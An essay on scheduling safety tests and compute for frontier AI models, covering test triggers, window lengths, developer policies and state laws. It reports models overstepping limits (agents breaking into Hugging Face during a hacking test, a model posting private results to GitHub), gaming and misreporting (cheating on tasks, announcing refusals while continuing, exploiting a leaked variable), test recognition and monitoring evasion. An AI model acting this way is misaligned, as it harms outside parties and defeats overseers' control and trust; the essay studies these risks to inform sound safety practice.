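# When to test AI models and buy computing power, and what delay costs

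## What is scheduled, and three kinds of delay

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies test a new model before they sell access to it, because the skills that make it useful can also make it dangerous. A model that writes good software may be able to break into computer networks, and one with extensive knowledge of biology may be able to help someone build a weapon. Outside groups and government institutes also run their own tests. Testing takes people, time and a lot of computing power (compute, for short), so somebody has to decide when to run each test, how long to give the testers, and when to buy the chips needed for both training and testing.

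Whether it is dangerous to delay testing a model or buying computing power depends on what "delay" means. People use the word for events that have little in common, and one of them is a safety measure. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model is made.

### From chips to release

A developer first has to buy or rent chips, well before it needs them. It then pretrains the model, a long run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After that, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and puts it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, during training. Once a checkpoint is good enough, the company's staff start using it for real work (internal deployment). The company then releases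 the model to people outside, sometimes to a small group first. Each later update changes the model that the testers saw.

Tests can fall almost anywhere along this line, but a benchmark run before a model is fine-tuned may be uninformative, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. During training, developers can instead watch for sudden jumps in easily measured indicators such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A model could therefore become much more capable in later training while its perplexity barely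 changed.

The heavier tests usually come near the end of training. The Frontier Model Forum says automated comparisons with older models take days. Closer study of a model near a danger threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if it reveals something worrying. Some developers keep testing while a limited group has access to the model. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations and gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

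Internal deployment deserves more attention than it usually gets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI now keeps training environments off the live internet, but once staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. The risk rises with that access. A developer that schedules its tests only by the release date can enter this stage without noticing.

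### What the tests look like

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled human needs to complete it. METR fitted a curve to the model's success rate against task length and used the curve to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

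A safety test checks how a model behaves and whether its safeguards work. In the same study, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three invented scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder, blackmail someone or leak secrets. In the first, an executive who is about to delete the AI system is trapped and in danger, and the system can cancel the emergency services. METR ran each scenario ten times, and the model never took the harmful action.

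A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show the most it can do. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt at a task and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works step by step, and the estimated time horizon was less than an hour. The comparison was preliminary and the task sets did not match exactly, but a tester who had tried only the Codex scaffold would have reported less than half the time horizon that METR found.

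METR is an outside evaluator, an organisation other than the developer that tests the model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and tokens. Outside evaluators have mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before release, but this is beginning to change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training runs.

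### GPT-5 in the summer of 2025

The test window is the number of days between an evaluator's first access to a model and the decision that the test is meant to inform. For example, METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. METR also dates its GPT-5 evaluation 7 August, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the work as pre-deployment, but the two earlier dates come only from the list.

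If they are right, METR had 22 days to reach preliminary results, and OpenAI had six more to act on them. The window was at most 28 days, because OpenAI must have decided to release the model by the release date. That was long compared with the windows for recent models.

Even so, a schedule like this has little slack. During the work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing and that it should ideally run the evaluations again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR collected most of its published results after the notice, so it spent much less time on the relevant model than the period between first access and first report.

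### One lost fortnight, three outcomes

If METR had received GPT-5 two weeks later, on 24 July, OpenAI could have handled the delay in three ways. Only the first row of this table shows what happened.

| | First access | Results | Release | Days of testing before results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 July | 1 August | 7 August | 22 |
| Test run late | 24 July | 15 August | 7 August | 22, the last 8 after release |
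| Test cut short | 24 July | 1 August | 7 August | 8 |
| Model held back | 24 July | 15 August | 21 August | 22 |

A late test can raise risk because a model may be dangerous before anyone has tested it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it in secret, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended while staff are using it or even during training. A test just before release is too late to prevent any of these that have already happened. Even if a company stops using a model, someone can still steal it from the company's servers. METR supports keeping pre-release tests, but asks developers, at a minimum, to also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

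How much a late test matters depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide release, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can deal with it closer to that point. It identifies three kinds of capability that could do harm earlier: acting autonomously, deceiving the testers, and anything a sophisticated attacker would steal the model to get. Delaying a test of whether the model helps novices with biology until shortly before release may reduce safety very little, but it is much harder to defend delaying a test of autonomous hacking while staff run the model on company systems. Very early tests can be uninformative, so a test is late only if it happens after the first date on which it could have been informative.

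Cutting a test short raises risk in a different way, by making testers more likely to miss problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. Evaluators can write prompts and use existing benchmarks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days.

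With the lost time, testers could do more runs and so rule out lower rates of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs show nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. METR's 30 clean runs therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 10%. With ten runs the limit would be about 26%, and with 300 about 1%. These limits are optimistic because they assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in real use. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise its tests fairly easily.

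More time would not solve every problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither estimate. It also warned that later models might get better at evading the developer's monitoring, and that traditional pre-release tests can't check for this because they lack the necessary deep access to internal systems.

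Holding a model back is supposed to lower risk. In the last row of the table, the testers get their full 22 days, and OpenAI gets the results before releasing the model to the public. Developers do accept slower releases for this reason. IT之家 reports that OpenAI believes requiring stronger safety evidence throughout training slows releases but gives it more confidence in going ahead.

But a hold protects people only from what it stops. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5 from the public until 21 August while its staff went on using it, METR's worries about theft and internal misuse would have applied throughout, and the results would still have come two weeks later than they did. A hold can also delay testing. When OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, it also halted their evaluation, according to IT之家. Whether delay raises risk therefore depends on the kind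 of delay. A late or shortened test may raise it, a hold usually should not, and a hold that leaves the model in internal use while testing waits may raise some risks but not others.

Buying compute late can delay tests or cut them short. The Frontier Model Forum lists sufficient compute among what developers typically arrange before an assessment so that testers can finish on time. METR's study of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included 385 runs on its two harder sets of tasks, which at a maximum of 32 million tokens per run could use up to about 12 billion tokens. If the chips are not available, testers must start later or make fewer attempts, with less compute for each. A late purchase can also delay training, which leaves less time for testing if the release date doesn't change.

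This is an inference from how developers prepare, and I would not treat it as a documented cause of any particular late test.

If a late purchase of computing power delays training, testing and release together, there is no untested model in the meantime, so the purchase adds no danger.

### Who pays for what

The cost of testing includes both running the test and fixing what it finds. Running the test requires compute, testers' hours and time from the developer's own staff, who have to supervise outside evaluators for as long as those evaluators have access. Fixing what it finds may require the developer to train the model to refuse certain requests or tighten security around it, and then test again. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that earlier assessment may help developers plan their safeguards and reduce the total burden of testing, but adds that assessing models during training still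 presents technical problems.

Waiting also means losing sales and whatever good the model would have done for its users. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively. Finally, testers may miss a danger, and the expected harm depends on how likely they are to miss it and how bad the consequences would be.

The three delays affect these costs differently. A late test costs about as much to run as one run on time, but it can make fixes more expensive and leave people exposed for longer. Cutting a test short saves money on the test and gets the model to market on time, but raises the chance of missing something. Holding the model back reduces that chance but gives up some of the value of an early release.

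A short test can waste the developer's money too. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and resources also reduce false alarms, in which evaluators overestimate what a model can do. A developer that believes a false alarm may pay for safeguards or a hold it didn't need. But the developer pays for the test, the fixes and most of the waiting, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people outside the company. A developer that considered only its own costs would therefore tend to test too little.

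## Choosing the events that trigger a test

A trigger is an event or date that obliges someone to run a test. The company or a regulator picks it before anyone knows how inconvenient the test will be. This limits a developer's freedom to delay, since one that would rather test less can usually find a reason to test later.

Developers can run tests before a large training run, after a set rise in training compute, on fixed dates, before internal deployment, or before or after release. Most companies combine several of these triggers. Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) found commitments on when or how often to test in nine of them. Some of those policies have changed since.

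### Before a large training run

Before a large training run, a developer can test its previous model, train and test smaller ones, and use the results to forecast what the large model will be able to do. It can also check whether its security would be adequate for that model. In January 2025, METR urged companies to forecast capabilities and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle.

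In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company wanted to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards, and gather more evidence of alignment (that a model acts as its developers intend). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August, ten days after the company made the hold public.

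That was a response to a bad summer, and standing rules of this kind are rarer. Magic, which builds coding models, says that if its models pass set benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will stop developing them until the tests are ready. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has a broader rule. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to act if they can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable.

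Testing at this point misses any ability the forecast fails to predict, such as one that appears suddenly at a larger scale or comes from fine-tuning months later. But it is the only one of the six triggers that occurs before the large model exists and can be stolen.

### After a set rise in training compute

More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a company knows how much it has used without running a test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives this as its reason for treating compute as an indicator. It aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

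Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, had the clearest rule. It required a comprehensive assessment once a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods, so a company can't avoid the trigger by training more efficiently.

Suppose a developer trains a model at a steady rate for nine months, without changing its methods, and uses six times as much compute as it used for the last model it tested. The fourfold trigger goes off at the end of month six. If the new model uses only three times as much compute, the trigger never goes off, however capable the model is.

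A trigger based on a ratio also makes tests less frequent as a run goes on. If a developer tests early in a run and again each time the total compute used has quadrupled, then after each test it must use three times as much compute as it has used so far to reach the next one. At a steady rate, that takes three times as long as the run has lasted so far.

The bigger weakness is that many gains in capability come from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which may take very little compute. Anthropic accepted this and added a second condition to its rule, under which a new assessment would also be due once six months' worth of such improvements had built up. It used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the improvements.

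Some rules also use compute for a different purpose, to determine which models they cover. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to match its practices to Californian and European rules. That framework depends on the compute thresholds in the law, unlike the company's own *Preparedness Framework*.

### At fixed dates

Testing on fixed dates can catch slow improvements that no single event would reveal, because the tests happen whether or not anyone thinks the model has changed. According to METR, Microsoft commits to a first-stage assessment of its models at least every six months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and tools. Signatories of the EU Code must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among their most capable on the market.

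Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes the reports. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report.

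California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires reports on a schedule. Every three months, or at another reasonable interval it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

The Californian deadline and Anthropic's are for reporting, not testing. A company can meet them with evidence that is months old unless a rule also requires fresh results. SB 53 is especially loose, because a developer that made no new assessment would have little to summarise.

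Fixed test dates also don't depend on what the company is doing. A quarterly test may fall a week before a major training run finishes, leaving the new model untested for almost three months.

### Before internal deployment

A test at this point can stop a dangerous model before hundreds of employees start giving it access to the company's code and systems. It can also reveal problems that come from training, and it is based on something much closer to the finished model than a forecast is.

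In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time. Containment is looser once staff are using the model, so OpenAI has to decide in the first review whether it can place more trust in the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with what OpenAI calls High capability. A model that reaches the higher Critical level needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. The 2025 version also covers AI agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document and building in safeguards earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite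 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The state laws require less. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, have nearly identical wording on internal use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Both require a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither law sets a minimum standard for that review. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, will require outside auditors from January 2028 to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate.

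A test triggered by internal deployment comes too late for anything that goes wrong during training. The trigger also depends on what counts as internal deployment. Access to a model usually expands from a few researchers to a team and then to the whole company, and if the trigger is defined with a word such as "extensively", a developer can easily decide that it hasn't been met yet.

### Before release

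Models reach the public through release, and almost every rule includes release as a trigger for testing. Testers get a nearly final model with its safeguards in place, just before the number of people who could misuse it rises from hundreds to millions.

Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. It may also run capability evaluations earlier, for instance when a pretraining or fine-tuning run ends, but these are optional under the framework's wording as quoted by METR. The EU Code requires a full assessment of systemic risk at least before a model goes on the market. Under SB 53, a developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer could therefore publish everything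 on release day, too late for outsiders to object.

Governments test at this point too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models for national security risks before public release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that the companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards. These versions help because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what the tester asked. The newer agreements allow testing in classified environments.

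The White House has added a framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for it, and officials had finished it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are meant to happen before wide release, but they are voluntary, so a planned release triggers a test only if the company agrees.

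A release test misses everything that happened earlier. By then the company has usually also set a release date and promised customers a product, so a bad result is harder to act on than it would have been two months before.

### After release

Users build new tools around a model, discover prompts that get past its safeguards, and use it for jobs its developer never thought of, so they find things that testers miss. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world, which is a good reason to test again later.

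Most companies tie retesting to changes they make themselves. Amazon re-evaluates a model before any major update that could meaningfully improve it. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies again if the company changes how people can use a model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. Google DeepMind assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities, but only until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. People may keep using the older model, and finding new uses for it, after that commitment ends.

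Under the EU Code, events outside the company can also be triggers. Signatories monitor their models on the market, take account of serious incidents, and widen their assessment if either gives them reason to. They must also update their report if the argument that the model is safe enough no longer holds.

A test after release can limit harm already under way, but it can't undo the harm. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't even withdraw the model.

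### How the company rules compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. One criterion was how often each company commits to evaluating its models. Anthropic scored 100%, Naver 90%, Microsoft 75%, G42 and Magic 50% each, and Google DeepMind 10%. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere scored zero, so the median was 5%.

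A company can score zero and still test its models, because the score depends on committing to a regular schedule. OpenAI and Amazon had not done so, though OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release and Amazon says it evaluates models throughout training. Stelling and colleagues also graded only published documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Anthropic's full marks are also out of date. They were for the rule in version 2.2 of its policy, which had both a time interval and a compute interval. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 while the study was being finished.

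I think the low scores matter mostly because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. A promise to test "on an ongoing basis" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months, so a company with the vaguer promise has a legal reason to keep it vague.

### The case for testing early

METR argued in January 2025 that AI can harm outsiders before it is released. Pre-release testing makes sense for cars and toys because their main danger is to the customer. METR compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take precautions long before anyone makes a product. It wants similar precautions from developers whose models could help build advanced biological weapons or automate AI research.

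The harms METR describes require tests at different times. Preventing employees from misusing a model requires testing it before they get access, and catching a model that starts acting on its own goals during training requires testing it then. Security against theft has to be in place before the weights exist, so the useful test for that harm is the forecast made before the training run. In 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research, also argued for early testing.

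A further reason, which has become stronger since METR wrote, is that companies now use their models to build the next ones. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. A model that quietly falsified experiments could damage its successor or the tests of its successor, so testing the first model late would leave the company unsure about both.

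OpenAI now accepts part of this. In an update on 18 August 2026, it said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### The Hugging Face incident

While taking a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached a database there. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

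This incident strongly supports METR's main claim. The public had access to neither version, yet Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered a real break-in. A test scheduled for the week before release would not have protected it.

But the break-in happened during a capability evaluation that OpenAI was running before release, so the test itself was the dangerous event. If the company had run the same evaluation a month earlier, in the same environment and with equally capable models, the attack might have come a month earlier too. The case for early testing therefore holds only if the developer can contain the model before running the test. Less capable checkpoints are easier to contain, which is another reason to start testing early in training.

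OpenAI also had an earlier warning. One of its unreleased models ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, the day before it announced the Hugging Face breach, so the GitHub incident happened about two months or more before the attack. Although the law didn't require it to, OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, studied its misbehaviour and improved the safeguards before bringing it back.

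An escape like that should trigger tests of the company's other models as well as the one that escaped, because none of the dates or stages in a normal schedule would have triggered a test in response. The state laws might not help either. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks even the Hugging Face break-in would not count as a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

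After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity. Automated systems check that activity as it happens, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff must then be ready to stop the work if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. Monitoring can catch misbehaviour between scheduled tests, but it won't reveal a dangerous skill that the model hasn't yet used.

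### Objections to testing early

**Fine-tuning and new tools may add abilities after an early checkpoint is tested.** A developer that tests in month three and finds nothing has therefore learned little about the model it will release in month nine.

This is true, but it applies mainly to reassuring results. If a half-trained model can already break into a network, the developer has learned something important, and it would be rash to count on further training to remove the skill. A clean early result justifies only continuing to the next stage. The developer must also decide what to do with the early checkpoint itself, such as whether to let staff use it, and testing that checkpoint directly informs the decision. A stronger objection is that testing many checkpoints costs more money than testing one.

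Test results go stale, even those from the day before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives one cause: as models become more capable, they get better at spotting things that look artificial, so a scenario that fooled one generation may be obvious to the next. Anthropic's old six-month limit and Microsoft's six-monthly assessments both give results an expiry date. I don't see how staleness could be a reason to wait, since a developer that tests only once will have stale results for longer.

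The hardest objection to answer is that immature tests mislead. A dangerous model can pass a bad test, and a company with a clean result may be less careful than one with no result. A bad test can also raise a false alarm and delay useful work.

OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Yet the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for telling a better model from a worse one, even though they were poor at measuring how often a model would misbehave.

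Holden Karnofsky argued in 2024 for starting with rough practices and revising them. This seems right to me, partly because developers find out what is wrong with a test by running it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which may lock in bad policies if they act too soon and leave people exposed if they act too late. SB 53 is an attempt to avoid both, because it makes companies produce evidence before lawmakers settle on stricter rules.

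But a company can later weaken a rough practice. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change, and that when a company publishes no record of its reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether it has learned something or is backsliding. They also cite Karnofsky's 2026 essay on version 3 of Anthropic's policy for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. That may be true, but it makes it more important for companies to explain each change publicly.

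How good a test needs to be depends on the decision it will support. A rough test is enough to justify a closer look or a few days' wait, but not to justify giving a powerful model to the whole staff.

### Front-loaded or staged testing

Someone persuaded by METR might conclude that a developer should front-load its testing, doing the heavy testing at the start. In staged testing, the developer runs cheap tests often and runs expensive ones only when a cheap test finds a possible problem or the model is about to reach more people.

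Staged testing is already the more common design. The EU Code calls for lighter tests at trigger points through a model's life and, at a minimum, a full assessment before the model goes on the market. The trigger points may depend on time, compute, stage of development or who has access. Microsoft looks for early signs of frontier capability during and after pretraining and studies a model more deeply if it finds them. Meta tests a first checkpoint and does further tests if the model performs well enough to cause concern.

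All of this depends on how well the preliminary test works. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes its model is below a danger threshold if another organisation's model has definitely tested below that threshold and scores higher on relevant public benchmarks. This saves a lot of work, but a model could do badly on the benchmarks and still be good at the dangerous task.

Repeating a cheap screening test helps less than it seems to. If a screen misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and the misses are independent, three screens will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the misses all come from the same blind spot, the figure stays at 30%. So I would run at least one thorough test whatever the screens find. The best time for it is before internal deployment, which first gives the model real access to anything.

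### A nine-month schedule

Suppose a model spends nine months in development. Training begins at the start of month one, staff begin using the model at the end of month seven, and the company releases it at the end of month nine. A dangerous capability could appear at any time. For simplicity, assume each test gives an instant result and never misses anything.

| Trigger | Tests at the end of | Longest time untested before release | Capabilities that could be in staff use untested |
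|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Month 9 | 9 months | Any |
| Before internal deployment | Month 7 | 7 months | Those that appear after month 7 |
| Every three months | Months 3, 6 and 9 | 3 months | Those that appear after month 6 |
| All three | Months 3, 6, 7 and 9 | 3 months | Those that appear after month 7 |

The quarterly trigger looks best if only the longest gap matters. But a capability that appears just after the month-six test reaches staff a month later and stays in use, untested, for two more months. A test before internal deployment would have caught it. With that trigger alone, however, the developer never tests capabilities that appear after month seven, and the public gets them untested.

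Even with all three triggers, a capability that appears just after staff start using the model can go untested for two months. The developer could cut that to one month by adding a test at the end of month eight.

Real tests also take time. METR appears to have needed 22 days to reach preliminary results on GPT-5. A similar delay would extend the three-month gap to nearly four months before anyone knew the results.

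Suppose the company delays the release by three months while its staff keep using the model. If only a release triggers a test, the test is delayed too. The longest gap between tests grows from nine months to twelve, and staff could spend five months using a dangerous model that nobody has tested. With quarterly tests, the longest gap is still three months.

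## Setting the length of the test window

Once a trigger requires a test, the length of the test window matters most to outside evaluators, who can't start until the developer gives them access. To judge whether a window is long enough, it helps to know what the test involves and how much of that work would go faster with more computing power.

### What fills the days

An evaluator first needs a working connection to the model. To measure dangerous capabilities, it also needs a version without content filters, and preferably one without trained refusals. The evaluator and the developer have to agree on security, confidentiality and what the evaluator may publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they follow an existing standard instead of negotiating new terms, and that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the work. Most of this can happen before the model is ready.

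The evaluator then adapts its tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. AISI gives a model tools, a prompting procedure and error handling, then sets it tasks such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Someone has to check that all this works with the new model, because a broken tool can make a model appear to lack a skill it has. AISI also runs its tests periodically on public models, so it already has scores to compare with the new model's.

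In the next step, elicitation, AISI tries different prompts and settings, fine-tunes the model for the task, looks for ways around its safeguards and builds software that extends what it can do. AISI tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another, because using the same tasks for both would exaggerate the model's ability.

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each test many times. When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it asked the model each of its knowledge questions at least 10 times and ran most of its protein-design tasks at least 20 times.

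After that, somebody has to read what the model did, because scores can mislead. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal but kept working and partly or fully completed the task. Anyone counting refusals would have recorded those runs as safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Transcripts showed that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

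Reporting adds considerable time to testing. AISI estimated that its lightest automated tests needed only a few days, but that quality checks and a report brought the total to one to two weeks. Developers also need time to read a report before publication. SecureBio lets them point out confidential business information but not remove unfavourable findings.

Finally, the test window has to leave time after the evaluator's report for the developer to fix what the evaluator found and for the evaluator to check the fix. If a test happens only after the release, the developer can use the result only to protect later users, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the model's biological capabilities before OpenAI released it to a limited group on 26 June 2026, but tested the safeguards only afterwards. SecureBio doesn't say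 that a shortage of time was the reason for this order. In the safeguard test, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

### Which steps go faster with more compute

Repeated runs benefit most from more computing capacity because they don't depend on each other. An evaluator with enough capacity can do hundreds at once, and the whole batch takes about as long as its slowest run.

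That slowest run can still be long. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. The model could already use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem), and the second stage couldn't begin until the first had finished. Running the experiment several times in parallel would have produced more attempts without shortening any of them.

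Outside evaluators often can't use more compute even if they can pay for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer caps their use. They hit the cap quickly and can't run large evaluations in the time they have. A developer could raise the cap to give testers more runs without delaying the release.

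Deeper access can also partly make up for a short test window. If evaluators can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, they need fewer samples to estimate how it behaves. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access. They also think extra documents about a model are less useful in a short window, because evaluators don't have time to study them.

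Automation helps with marking. AISI uses models to mark open-ended answers against rubrics written by experts, and checks the results against human experts' marks. The experts can do most of their work before the window opens. But automated marking can fail. OpenAI found that the public marking software for one hacking benchmark couldn't reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to investigate each case.

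Elicitation and expert judgement depend more on people. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5 during the assessment. More biologists could have done this in fewer days, but they would have needed similar expertise, and these three had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, are slower still. AISI places them in its most demanding tier of testing, which can take several weeks.

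### The documented windows

The length of time an evaluator has access to a model can differ from the time it spends working on it. For example, the evaluator may receive the model on Monday and spend until Thursday getting its tests to run, or it may finish a week before release. Published accounts often give only one of these times, so the table lists them separately.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access before release | Stated working time |
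|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before; access not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | Not stated |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | From 15 days before release | Up to 12 days |
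| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before release | Up to 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 28 days before release | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | From 7 days before release | Less than a week |
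| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Testing began 11 days before release | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming |
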